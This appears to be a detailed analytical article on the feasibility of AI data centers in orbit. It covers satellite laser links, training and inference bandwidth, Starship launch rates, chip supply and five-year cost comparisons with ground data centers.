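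A laser beam spreads as it travels, so halving the distance between two satellites quadruples the power received. After 5,000 kilometers, a beam from a telescope 10 centimeters wide covers a circle at least 95 meters in radius, and an identical telescope receives only 0.0016 milliwatts from a 5-watt laser. At 300 kilometers, it would receive about 0.44 milliwatts. That is enough for 24 of the transceivers that ground data centers use, which need 0.24 milliwatts in total. Each transceiver uses a different wavelength and carries 0.4 Tb/s, so together they would carry 9.6 Tb/s.

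If power were the only limit, the satellites could therefore fly hundreds of kilometers apart. Below about 5 kilometers, the receiver catches most of the beam, so moving the satellites closer adds little power. But at shorter distances, the beams are narrow enough for several to run side by side through the same 10-centimeter opening, with room for 4 at 1.25 kilometers or 16 at 320 meters. Sixteen beams could carry about 154 Tb/s, slightly more than a rack's network connection on the ground.

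Google is still far from that. In a laboratory test, it sent 0.8 Tb/s each way across a short gap. That is a twelfth of what one full beam should carry, and neither end was moving as a satellite would. The two satellites due in 2027 should give a more realistic test.

The satellites would hold their formation mostly without fuel. Each follows a slightly different orbit with the same period, so it loops around the center of the cluster once per lap of Earth. The periods have to match closely because a satellite whose average altitude is one meter too high falls behind by about 9 meters per lap, or nearly 140 meters a day, as much as the gap to its neighbor.

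Earth's uneven gravity, caused mainly by the bulge at the equator, slowly distorts the pattern. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a small change to the cluster's shape would limit the drift to less than 3 meters per second per year for a satellite 1 kilometer from the center, and thrusters would correct the rest. The thin air at that altitude matters less if it slows every satellite equally, but satellites with different masses or panel angles would drift apart. Google proposes controlling the formation with a machine-learning model and expects the formation to need only modestly more fuel than satellites flying alone.

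A cluster of the same size could hold many more satellites. *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (Pénot and Balakrishnan, 2026) describes a way to fit 367 by tilting the formation 60 degrees, which makes it turn like a rigid wheel. Neighboring satellites then stay a fixed distance apart and never block one another's lasers. Some of the satellites would serve as network switches.

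Flying satellites in a close formation works only if they are much smaller than the gaps between them. AI1 is 70 meters across, which would leave 30 meters between satellites whose centers are 100 meters apart. A group of 81 satellites with AI1's average power would supply their chips with less than 10 megawatts, while the ordinary DataBank building in Virginia draws 13.

### Starmind's separate satellites

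SpaceX does not plan to join its satellites as tightly. On its Starmind page, SpaceX describes AI1 as a satellite with "localized compute" that sends its results through Starlink. It says lasers will connect the satellites but gives no connection speed. If AI1 uses V3's lasers, each satellite will be a fast computer with slow connections to the others.

The Decoder objects that nobody can yet reproduce in orbit the tight coupling of a modern rack. This is true of links between satellites, but GPUs within a single satellite could still have fast connections if the adapted rack preserves them.

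Another option is to build larger satellites, so that more of the connections are wires or fibers. Gaalema and colleagues propose a 2.2-kilometer satellite in which copper links would carry 0.8 Tb/s across the half meter between panels. In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), Bargatin, Jin and colleagues propose stringing thousands of small computers along a tether several kilometers long and connecting them with optical fiber, but they intend the design only for inference and call the links that training needs impractical in orbit.

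### Exchanging a large model's gradients

The links matter because training can require racks to exchange a lot of data. Suppose 81 racks train a model with a trillion parameters, each holding a full copy. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 2 terabytes. In a common method, the racks first pass pieces of the gradients around and add them up, then pass the sums around. Each rack therefore sends almost 4 terabytes in every training step.

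Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. If each rack handles 100,000 tokens per step and does half a quintillion (5 × 10¹⁷) useful calculations a second, about 40 percent of Nvidia's advertised speed for 8-bit numbers, the computing takes:

(6 × 10¹² × 10⁵) ÷ (5 × 10¹⁷) = 1.2 seconds

The table adds the time needed to send the gradients. Its first row imagines links between racks as fast as those inside a rack.

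| Link between machines | Time to send 4 terabytes | Share of each step spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as inside a rack, 864 Tb/s | 0.04 s | 97% |
| Ground network, 130 Tb/s | 0.25 s | 83% |
| Google's target, 10 Tb/s | 3.2 s | 27% |
| Six Starlink V3 lasers, 2.4 Tb/s | 13 s | 8% |
| One Starlink V3 laser, 0.4 Tb/s | 80 s | 1.5% |

Programs can send some gradients while they are still computing others. On the ground, that could keep chips from ever waiting for gradients, but with V3 lasers the chips would still be idle more than 90 percent of the time. Giving each rack ten times as many tokens per step would raise the share of time the chips spend computing to 47 percent with six V3 lasers. However, a model learns less from each token once the steps become too large.

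### The July 2026 study of network limits

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, by Kees van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology, applies similar reasoning to a full-size data center. It compares 8,000 racks on the ground, which together draw about a gigawatt, with 8,000 satellites that carry one rack each. On the ground, layers of switches give any rack a fast path to any other. Each satellite connects only to its nearest neighbors, using four lasers in a flat grid or six in a cube. Opposite edges of the grid also connect. Each laser carries 0.1 Tb/s.

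The main measure is how much data can cross from one half of the network to the other.

| Network | Data crossing the middle | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 28,800 terabytes per second | 4 microseconds |
| Satellites in a cube | 10 terabytes per second | 600 microseconds |
| Satellites in a flat grid | 2.25 terabytes per second | 1,800 microseconds |

Van Berkel estimates that training a trillion-parameter model takes about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. At that ratio, the flat grid could do at most 1.1 quintillion calculations a second and the cube 5 quintillion, compared with about 2,000 quintillion on the ground. Training in orbit would be roughly 400 to 1,800 times slower. Van Berkel therefore rules out affordable training of the largest models in orbit within two or three years and considers even ten years optimistic, but finds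 inference promising if each satellite works alone, because the network between satellites then hardly matters.

These ratios are rough, as the study acknowledges. The lasers in the study transmit data only a quarter as fast as Starlink V3's. At Google's target of 10 Tb/s, training in orbit would be only about 4 to 18 times slower by the same calculation.

The study's model also makes the ground network look faster than it is. It counts only data crossing the middle of the network, but a rack with a full copy of the AI model must also receive all the averaged gradients through its own connections. By the study's figures, those connections are about 100 to 140 times as fast as a satellite's, which is still a large enough gap to support the conclusion for Starlink-type lasers.

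The ten-year forecast is less certain. Pénot and Balakrishnan's formula implies that 8,000 satellites could fit within a radius of about 3 kilometers, if operators could safely control the cluster. Software might help even more. Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to averaging gradients across all machines, but the machines could do it less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method that let eight groups of chips communicate 500 times less without making a small model worse. If this worked equally well for the largest models, even one V3 laser would keep the chips in the example above busy almost 90 percent of the time. It would also let companies train models across many small sites on Earth, wherever they could find power.

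### Answering a request from orbit

Inference needs far less communication. Qwen3-235B, an openly available model with 235 billion parameters, takes up about a quarter of a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, so a satellite carrying one could hold the model and about 1,600 conversations of 32,000 tokens each.

Suppose a user sends this model a prompt of 8,000 tokens, about 6,000 words, and receives a 500-token answer. A 0.4 Tb/s laser can send the prompt, about 32 kilobytes, in less than a microsecond, so most of the extra delay comes from distance.

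In *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026) calculate that a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel up to a satellite at 650 kilometers and back if the user is directly below its orbit. A user 10,000 kilometers to the side would wait about 80 milliseconds if other satellites relayed the signal, or 150 if it went through a ground station and fiber. A dawn-dusk orbit is farthest from places where it is noon or midnight, so the delay is often longest in the middle of the working day.

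Their figures imply that a ground system needs a little over half a second to read the prompt. At 100 tokens per second, writing the answer takes another 5 seconds. The trip to orbit would add at most 3 percent, which most people using a chatbot wouldn't notice.

The delay matters more for AI agents, which repeatedly use programs and data on other computers. If an agent in orbit makes 100 requests to computers on Earth, and each depends on the result of the last, 80-millisecond round trips add 8 seconds in total. Troch and colleagues recommend keeping the model close to the tools it often uses. The rack's 36 ordinary processors could run many of those tools in orbit, but a company's files and databases would mostly stay on the ground.

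Sending the answers to the ground should be manageable. Bargatin and colleagues estimate that inference typically needs about 10 gigabits per second of downlink per megawatt, or 1.2 gigabits per second for a satellite like AI1. A million such satellites would need 1,200 terabits per second, equal to the full user downlink of 1,200 Starlink V3 satellites. Heavy use of video could require 50 to 100 times as much.

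Some operators may still want to split inference between satellites, for example by having one process the prompt and another generate the answer. The first satellite must send the second its KV cache, the stored results of processing the prompt, which takes up 3.15 gigabytes for an 8,000-token prompt. Sending the cache at 0.4 terabits per second takes 63 milliseconds, and moving the satellites from 300 meters to 1,000 kilometers apart adds only 3 milliseconds. Starmind's satellites could therefore share work this way if their lasers are fast enough.

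Ground data centers also split the work inside each layer of a model, which is much harder in orbit because the chips must exchange data twice per layer for every token. Qwen3-235B has 94 such layers, so satellites 100 kilometers apart would spend 63 milliseconds per token waiting for signals and could generate no more than 16 tokens a second. Troch and colleagues find that satellites must be within about 1 to 3 kilometers of each other to generate 100 tokens a second with little delay, which requires a cluster like Google's.

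### Processing data that satellites collect

The strongest case for computing in orbit is processing data that is already there. Suppose an imaging satellite collects a terabyte of pictures and can send data to the ground at 1 gigabit per second for 10 minutes per pass. It would need 14 passes to send them all. If an onboard computer found the ships in the pictures and produced a one-megabyte list, the satellite could send the list in less than a hundredth of a second.

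Thummala and Falco (2025), in *When to compute in space*, propose a scoring method for choosing where to process such data. The more a task shrinks the data, the stronger the case for doing it in orbit. Urgency also matters. In their made-up example, a satellite must detect a cyberattack within 250 milliseconds. The satellite's own computer takes 90 milliseconds and an orbital data center takes 180, but both options on the ground would miss the deadline.

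Unlike most uses of orbital computing, this one has already been done in flight, including by the European and Chinese satellites that process their own pictures. Operators have also begun to update AI software after launch. In November 2025, they uploaded the language model Qwen3 to satellites already in orbit, according to *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* (2026). *AI Infrastructure in Space* reports that a new update method cut transmission times by an average of 57 percent on the Chinese satellite BUPT-2. Measurements from its predecessor, BUPT-1, showed that heat and available energy limited how much computing that satellite could do.

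But the market is small, and even great success in it would move only a tiny share of the world's computing off Earth. ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab's planned network of 2,800 satellites, for example, would have about as much computing power as one or two Vera Rubin racks, even if every satellite matched the best of the first twelve.

### Which work could move

A satellite with a full rack could handle most chatbot requests, long written answers and the processing of satellite data. It could also help with reinforcement learning, a part of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the results. Separate satellites could make the attempts and send them to the ground, where tightly linked chips would update the model. Sending a satellite a new one-terabyte copy of the model over a V3 laser would take 20 seconds.

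Satellites would need to fly in close formation to speed up inference by splitting a model's layers across them, or to train a mid-sized model together. Training the largest models will stay on Earth until much faster lasers or less frequent communication proves practical at that scale. Robots and cars that must react within a few milliseconds will need their own computers or a nearby data center.

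Starcloud's Philip Johnston co-wrote a 2024 white paper titled "Why we should train AI in space", but in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* he expects inference to dominate early computing in orbit.

If Musk's September prediction is correct, at most 0.5 percent of all computing will remain on Earth. Based on the electricity the IEA expects data centers to use in 2030, that is about half a gigawatt, roughly a third of the power planned for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County. For the prediction to come true, the largest training runs would have to move to orbit, or inference would have to grow so much that training becomes a negligible part of computing.

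## How many launches and satellites the plan needs

Musk's plan is to launch a million tons of satellites a year, adding 100 gigawatts of computing at 100 kilowatts per ton. The plan goes back to an October 2025 post, which *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* quotes. If each Starship carries 100 tons, the plan takes 10,000 launches a year, or 27 a day, which is one every 53 minutes.

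SpaceX's first design falls short of 100 kilowatts per ton, so the real number would be higher. The table repeats the calculation for heavier satellites, each supplying its chips with an average of 120 kilowatts. The last column counts only the launches needed to keep a million satellites in orbit if each lasts five years, a typical design life in low Earth orbit.

| Basis for the mass | Mass of one satellite | Launches a day to add 100 GW a year | Launches a day to maintain a million satellites |
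|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's 100 kW per ton | 1.2 t | 27 | 7 |
| AI1's 70 kW per ton, if that means average power | 1.7 t | 39 | 9 |
| AI1's 70 kW per ton, if that means peak power | 2.1 t | 49 | 12 |
| Turyshev's estimate, low end | 4.1 t | 93 | 22 |
| Turyshev's estimate, high end | 7.1 t | 162 | 39 |

Maintaining a constellation of a million satellites with five-year lives would take 200,000 replacements a year, about 550 a day. At AI1's published mass, each year's replacements would weigh 340,000 to 430,000 tons. At the high end of Turyshev's range, they would weigh 1.4 million tons, so Musk's million tons a year would not be enough to maintain the constellation.

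The satellites' short lives also limit total capacity. If SpaceX launched 100 gigawatts a year, the total in orbit would level off at 500 gigawatts after five years, because every new satellite would then replace a dead one. SpaceX would also need many more satellites than it has proposed. At AI1's size, 100 gigawatts would take about 830,000 satellites, so one year's launches would nearly fill the proposed million-satellite constellation.

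Musk's long-term numbers are ten times larger. On an August 4 earnings call, he forecast well over a million tons a year and "probably ultimately 10 million" (SpaceX, 2026). At 100 kilowatts per ton and five-year lives, 10 million tons a year would support 5,000 gigawatts in orbit. If data centers on the ground used the 108 gigawatts that the IEA expects in 2030, orbit would have about 98 percent of the total, below the 99.5 percent needed to round up to Musk's 100. He told investors that factories on the Moon could eventually make solar panels and radiators and launch satellites from there, an idea he admitted sounds "totally nuts".

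### What rockets carry today

On the same call, Musk said SpaceX's Falcon rockets deliver roughly 2,500 tons a year and the rest of the world about 300. His SpaceX figure is a little high. SpaceX reported 1,041 tons on 78 launches in the first half of 2026, a pace of about 2,100 tons a year, and its June filing implies about 2,200 tons in 2025. Adding Musk's 300 tons for everyone else gives a world total of roughly 2,500 tons in 2025 and a similar pace in 2026, so a million tons is about 400 times the current yearly total.

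The gap in satellite numbers is smaller but still very large. SpaceX launched its 3,000th Starlink of 2025 late that year, according to AllMind, and Starlinks make up most of the satellites launched worldwide. Starmind's upkeep alone would take more than 60 times as many satellites a year. Every 19 days, it would need about 10,200 replacements, which is roughly the number of Starlink satellites working at the end of June 2026.

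### Starship's flights in 2026

Starship has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage that SpaceX calls the ship. The plan needs both to fly repeatedly. Until September 2026, SpaceX had deliberately kept every test flight just short of orbit.

On September 28, Flight 14 put a ship in orbit for the first time and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) recounts that one of the ship's six engines shut down during the climb and that SpaceX's commentator told viewers the ship would not go on to orbit. Controllers then decided that the engines they still needed were healthy, and a 19-second burn put the ship in an orbit about 275 kilometers up. According to SpaceX's own account, reposted in *SpaceX Report* (David, 2026), all 26 satellites made contact soon after release. SpaceX brought the ship down in the Pacific after less than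 two orbits instead of the planned six.

Flight 15 lifted off on November 13 with 26 more Starlink satellites. The ship circled Earth 14 times and, after 22 and a half hours, returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it between two mechanical arms, according to Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) also reported the September deployment and the November catch. SpaceX had meant to catch the booster too, but it splashed down offshore because of a fuel-system alarm.

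The November landing is progress on the hardest part of the plan. An upper stage reenters much faster than a booster, and nobody had caught one from orbit before. Musk said in August that he considered the heat shield problem solved. The landing makes that more believable, but SpaceX still has to inspect the shield for wear.

### What Starship has not yet shown

SpaceX has not yet reflown a ship. In September, Musk said he expected to refly a ship and a booster "either at the end of this year or, more likely, early next year", and to achieve rapid reuse in 2027. The tower had caught three boosters on earlier test flights, but none of the current version.

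The flight rate is also very low, with the last two flights 46 days apart. On a call in August, Musk predicted "at least one flight a day" within about a year. At 100 tons per flight, that rate could launch 2 to 2.6 gigawatts of AI1s a year if the rockets carried nothing else. He also said on the call that SpaceX would try to catch a ship on Flight 14, at the end of August. Flight 14 flew a month late with no catch planned, and the catch came in November. A delay of two and a half months is minor for a new rocket but large for a forecast made less than a month ahead.

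A ship that takes one day to return and another for checks can fly only every second day, so SpaceX would need about 55 ships to launch 27 times a day. The engines would also have to be much more reliable than on Flight 14, when three of the 39 malfunctioned. At that rate, 27 launches a day would mean about 80 faulty engines daily. However, one flight is too few to establish a rate, and Flight 15 went more smoothly.

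Starship has also not carried 100 tons of satellites in a single launch. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates that a Starlink V3 weighs about 2 tons, which would put the payload of each of the last two flights at about 52 tons. The same study assumes 200 tons per launch, which would halve all the launch numbers above. SpaceX plans larger versions of the rocket, so 200 tons may be possible later.

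Starship has also never flown to a dawn-dusk orbit, which is near-polar. Earth's rotation adds about 420 meters per second to a rocket launched due east from Texas, but almost nothing to one heading for a near-polar orbit, which can therefore carry less. A rocket flying south from Starbase, SpaceX's Texas launch site, would also soon pass over Mexico. The site SpaceX plans in Louisiana has hundreds of kilometers of open water to its south.

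Launch timing may be a bigger obstacle. A launch site passes under the dawn-dusk orbit only twice a day, around sunrise and sunset. Launching at another time would leave the satellites in the wrong orbital plane, and changing planes takes a lot of fuel or months of drifting. If each pad could launch once in each window, 27 launches a day would take 14 pads. At AI1's published mass, SpaceX would need 20 to 25 pads.

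SpaceX told investors in August that it was preparing multiple pads at Starbase and at two Florida sites, Pad 39A and Pad 37, to support "thousands of Starship launches per year". In May 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration approved up to 25 Starship launches a year from Starbase, and federal reviews considered 44 a year from Pad 39A and 76 from Pad 37. The total of 145 is far short of the thousands SpaceX plans for, and could add only about 0.8 to 1 gigawatt of AI1s a year. Regulators can raise these limits, but 10,000 launches a year would mean almost continuous noise and airspace closures around the pads.

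*Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Musk has also suggested reaching one launch an hour within four to five years. That is 8,760 launches a year, which is close to the number his original arithmetic requires but only about 50 to 60 percent of the number needed given AI1's published mass.

SpaceX will have to divide Starship's early flights among AI satellites, Starlink satellites and preparations for NASA's Moon landings. Musk wants about 1,000 Starlink V3 satellites in orbit by around the second quarter of 2027. At 26 per launch, that requires about 36 more flights by the end of June 2027, or five a month. How close SpaceX gets to that rate will be an early sign of how realistic its later dates are.

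### Gigasat and the production schedule

SpaceX plans to build AI1 at a plant called Gigasat in Bastrop, Texas. Grush and Arroyo report that it will cover more than 11 million square feet (about a million square meters) and include several buildings for making solar panels. Uko (2026) reports in *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* that in June SpaceX aimed to produce a gigawatt's worth of satellites a year by late 2027, and that Musk said 100 gigawatts might be possible by 2030. To get from the first figure to the second, output would have to grow more than fourfold every year for three years.

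A gigawatt a year requires 6,700 to 8,300 AI1 satellites, or 18 to 23 a day. SpaceX launched about eight Starlinks a day in 2025, and an AI1 should weigh at least twice as much as one of those. The required rate is ambitious for a new factory but not absurd for a company that already mass-produces satellites. The late-2027 target is also a production rate, so the factory could reach it in December without having built many satellites by then.

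A shortage of solar cells is unlikely to delay the first few gigawatts. Basenor's *SpaceX Is Building a 10 GW Solar Factory in Bastrop, Texas* describes a plant whose planned output would supply about 67,000 AI1s a year, eight times the most that SpaceX needs for its first target. Adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year would take about 125 gigawatts of panels. Factories worldwide already make several hundred gigawatts of panels a year, mostly in China, but SpaceX would still need cells light and durable enough for orbit.

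SpaceX said in a June filing that it would start deploying its first satellites as early as 2028, but in August Musk said the company expected to start launching them in 2027. *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, repeated the 2027 date on September 10. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the 2027 satellites could be prototypes. On its Starmind page, though, SpaceX still promises production and deployment of "thousands of AI satellites starting as soon as late 2027".

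### The supply of chips

Starmind would also need 72 million GPUs for a million satellites carrying 72 each, and another 14.4 million every year to replace a fifth of them. SpaceX would need about 60 million GPUs a year to add 100 gigawatts annually, which is more power than SemiAnalysis expects all new US data centers to have in 2030.

SpaceX's long-term plan is to get chips from Terafab, a factory to be built in Grimes County, Texas, according to *Teksas staje się sercem kosmicznej AI?* (Wojciechowska, 2026). Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies* names Tesla and Intel as partners. Grush and Arroyo say the plant would be 100 million square feet, about nine times the size of Gigasat. Advanced chip plants usually take several years to build and longer to produce reliable chips in volume, so Terafab probably can't supply chips for many satellites before 2030. Musk said in August that SpaceX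 had decided to build exclusively on Nvidia's chips.

Those chips are scarce wherever they run. Musk told investors that memory is now the main limit, with output growing about 20 percent a year and demand about 200 percent. He also said SpaceX wants "far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than we have GPUs" on the ground. In August he expected SpaceX to have about 15 gigawatts of power capacity by the end of 2027, but closer to 10 gigawatts of computing. If that happens, SpaceX will be short of chips rather than electricity, and any chip it launches that year could have run at a ground site with spare power.

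Sending a chip to orbit also delays the revenue from it. Johnsen said SpaceX's new computing equipment on the ground pays for itself in less than a year. If a chip spent three months waiting for a satellite and a launch, SpaceX would lose earnings worth more than a quarter of the chip's cost. Running the chip in orbit has to offer an advantage large enough to make up for that loss.

### Capacity in orbit by 2030

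Starship's flight rate will probably limit Starmind for the rest of the decade. The estimates below assume that large-scale deployment starts in 2028, that half of all Starship flights carry AI1s, and that each of those flights carries 40. Kennedy gives SpaceX's range as 30 to 50 satellites per flight.

The slow case assumes Starship will fly as often as Falcon 9 did in the three years after SpaceX first reused a booster in 2017, which was about 56 times. The middle case assumes 100 Starship launches in 2028, 250 in 2029 and 500 in 2030. The fast case assumes Musk's figure of one flight a day as the average for 2028, then three a day in 2029 and ten a day in 2030.

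| Case | Starship launches, 2028–2030 | AI1s in orbit at the end of 2030 | Average computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 56 | 1,100 | 0.13 GW |
| Middle | 850 | 17,000 | 2 GW |
| Fast | 5,110 | 102,000 | 12 GW |

About 2 gigawatts therefore seems plausible, though even that is generous compared with the record of Falcon 9, which did not pass 100 launches in a year until 2024. If AI1 weighs 4 tons instead of 2, the middle case drops to about 1.2 gigawatts. A 2-gigawatt system would be by far the largest computing system ever put in space, but its power would equal only about 2 percent of the average power the IEA expects data centers to use in 2030.

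In the middle case, SpaceX would need about 720,000 GPUs for its satellites in 2030, which Nvidia could probably supply. In the fast case, it would need more than 5 million that year, drawing almost 9 gigawatts. That approaches what SpaceX hopes to install on the ground in all of 2027, so chips could limit the plan as much as rockets do.

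## What computing in orbit would cost

Customers will use SpaceX's satellites only if the price is competitive. Chips cost the same to buy wherever they run, so orbital data centers have to save money on everything else.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of servers. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion, or about $30,000 per kilowatt, and the building, electrical equipment, cooling and land account for the other $14 billion. Running one kilowatt of hardware nonstop for five years takes 43,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $3,500, or 12 percent of the price of the hardware.

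The cost of electricity is even smaller compared with what customers pay. If the 110,000 chips that Google rents from SpaceX draw as much power as Nvidia's GB300s, Google pays about $50,000 a year per kilowatt, while the electricity costs SpaceX about $700. Free sunlight is therefore a weak reason to move chips to orbit, unless power on the ground is unavailable at any reasonable price.

### The cost of launching a kilowatt

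The launch cost depends on the price per kilogram and on how much power the satellite supplies for its weight:

launch cost per kilowatt = price per kilogram × 1,000 ÷ watts per kilogram

At Musk's target of 100 watts per kilogram, launching a satellite at $1,500 per kilogram would cost $15,000 per kilowatt, more than four times the cost of the electricity saved. At $200 per kilogram, the launch would cost $2,000 per kilowatt, less than the electricity. But even AI1, as SpaceX describes it, would not meet the 100-watt target. The table repeats the calculation for heavier satellites.

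| Basis for the mass | Watts per kg | At $3,360 per kg | At $1,500 per kg | At $200 per kg | At $50 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's target | 100 | $33,600 | $15,000 | $2,000 | $500 |
| AI1, if SpaceX counts average power | 70 | $48,000 | $21,400 | $2,900 | $700 |
| AI1, if SpaceX counts peak power | 56 | $60,000 | $26,800 | $3,600 | $900 |
| Turyshev, low estimate of mass | 29 | $114,200 | $51,000 | $6,800 | $1,700 |
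| Turyshev, high estimate of mass | 17 | $198,200 | $88,500 | $11,800 | $3,000 |

The highest price is what SpaceX charges for a full Falcon 9, $74 million for up to 22 tons. The $1,500 is the current launch cost according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI.

Launching a whole 2.1-ton AI1 would cost $3.2 million at $1,500 per kilogram, almost as much as its $3.6 million of chips. At $200 per kilogram, the launch would cost about $430,000, nearly the same as the $420,000 of electricity its chips would use on the ground in five years.

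### A full comparison for one kilowatt

Moving a data center to orbit changes other costs besides electricity and launch. The next table adds these over five years, using the heavier reading of AI1's published mass.

| Cost per kilowatt of chips | Ground | Orbit, launch at $1,500 per kg | Orbit, launch at $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Building with power and cooling equipment, or satellite | $7,100 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
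| Launch | – | $26,800 | $3,600 |
| Electricity for the chips | $3,500 | – | – |
| Electricity for cooling and other overhead | $700 | – | – |
| Staff, upkeep and taxes, or data links | $1,600 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Extra satellites to make up for failed chips | – | $8,000 | $2,200 |
| Total | $42,900 | $71,800 | $42,800 |

The ground total is close to an Epoch AI estimate of $8.5 million a year per megawatt, or $42,500 per kilowatt over five years. A building outlasts several generations of chips, so the table spreads the building's $14,000 cost over 20 years at 8 percent interest and counts five years of payments. The figures for staff, upkeep and taxes come from *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*.

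The data-link cost is based on the assumptions that inference sends about 4.5 gigabytes to the ground per kilowatt-hour, in line with the estimate by Bargatin and colleagues, and that sending each gigabyte costs a cent. SpaceX might pay less because it owns Starlink.

To account for failed chips, the table uses Forethought's assumption that a satellite loses 9 percent of its computing each year, which Forethought bases on Meta's experience with Llama 3. A data center on the ground can put new chips in the same racks, but in orbit each failed chip also wastes part of the satellite and its launch. At 9 percent a year, the average loss over five years is about 20 percent, so the operator needs 25 percent more satellites to make up for it. The 9 percent rate is probably too high, since not every fault Meta counted was permanent.

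The least certain number is the $5,000 per kilowatt for a satellite without its chips, because SpaceX has not said what AI1 will cost. Forethought's estimates imply roughly $3,300 to $5,400 per kilowatt, including about $1,200 for the solar array. At $5,000 per kilowatt, AI1 without its chips would cost $600,000, which is very little for a spacecraft that spans 70 meters. If it costs more than about $1 million, computing in orbit will be more expensive than computing on the ground, even if launches are free.

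With these assumptions, AI1 breaks even at a launch price of about $210 per kilogram. A satellite that met Musk's target of 100 watts per kilogram would break even at about $370, and one with the mass Turyshev expects would break even at $60 to $110.

Chips make up 70 percent of the cost of computing on the ground, so orbit could be at most 30 percent cheaper, even if satellites, launches and data links were free. If SpaceX made its own chips for much less, at $10,000 per kilowatt, buildings and electricity would make up about half the cost on the ground, and orbit could save a larger share.

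### Why published estimates disagree

Published estimates differ mostly because they count different costs and assume different satellite masses.

| Analysis | Mass per kilowatt | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | 21 kg in the best case | Launch with ground electricity | Roughly equal at $200 per kg |
| Turyshev | 40 kg | Launch and satellite with ground buildings and equipment | Equal at $250 to $1,000 per kg for launch and satellite together |
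| *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* | 10 kg | Launch with a whole ground data center | Launch is a small cost at $200 per kg |
| Forethought | About 35 to 44 kg | All costs over five years | Roughly equal at $100 per kg |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues divide the cost of launching existing satellites by the power of their solar panels and by their lifespan. At $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink V2 Mini costs about $810 per kilowatt per year. US data centers pay $570 to $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of power, depending on local prices and on how much extra power they use for cooling. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say this is not a full economic analysis, and they leave out the cost of building the satellite. A Starlink also doesn't carry the large radiators that AI chips need. Launch costs would therefore stop ruling out the idea at $200 per kilogram, but computing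 in orbit could still be more expensive than on the ground.

Turyshev's method includes the cost of the satellite. He assumes buildings and equipment on the ground cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, not counting chips. A satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt can match that only if construction and launch together cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Even the top of that range is less than a third of Falcon 9's list price for launch alone.

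Epoch's figure of $14,000 per kilowatt on the ground gives an allowance of $350 per kilogram for building and launching the satellite. If Starship brought launch costs down to $100 per kilogram, SpaceX would have $250 per kilogram left to build it. Every additional $1,000 per kilowatt for data links or operations would reduce that by $25 per kilogram.

Turyshev also calculates how much satellite failures add to the cost of each year of computing. If a fraction λ of the working satellites fails each year and the mission lasts T years, the cost rises by this factor:

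λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

Losing 10 percent of the satellites a year over five years raises the cost by 27 percent, and losing 20 percent a year raises it by 58 percent. These figures do not count chips that fail on the remaining satellites.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives a much more favorable estimate of launch costs. It uses Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, at which a gigawatt of capacity would weigh 10,000 tons and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram. It compares this with $35 billion to $60 billion for a ground data center. But the ground figure includes chips, which the operator would also have to buy for orbit, and the $2 billion excludes the cost of building the satellites.

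The study's breakdown of ground costs also differs from Epoch's, even though it cites Epoch as a source. It puts computing hardware at $12 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt and everything else at about $28 billion to $43 billion, two to three times Epoch's $14 billion. This makes the part that orbit could save look much larger. Even so, the study's rough estimate is that training in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground, because the links between satellites are slow.

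Forethought has the most complete comparison. It assumes $25.6 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt in every case and adds all other costs over five years.

| Case | Five-year cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Ground, with a grid connection | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar panels and gas turbines | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar panels and batteries | $42.5 billion |
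| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter servers and better radiators, so launch prices account for only part of the savings. In the best case, orbit is 19 percent cheaper than a ground data center with a grid connection. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, it is 7 percent cheaper, a difference well within the estimate's uncertainty.

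Forethought also gives a higher threshold of $250 per kilogram, but only for the power supply. A solar array like those on Starlink V3 weighs 17.6 kilograms and costs about $1,200 for each kilowatt it supplies continuously. An off-grid plant on the ground, with solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine, costs $5,590. The two are equal when:

launch price = ($5,590 − $1,200) ÷ 17.6 kg ≈ $250 per kilogram

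This calculation counts the full cost of the ground plant against five years of use. If the plant lasted 20 years and its owner paid 8 percent interest, the five-year cost would be roughly $2,850, and the threshold would fall to about $94 per kilogram. The overall comparison does spread the cost of ground buildings and equipment over 20 years.

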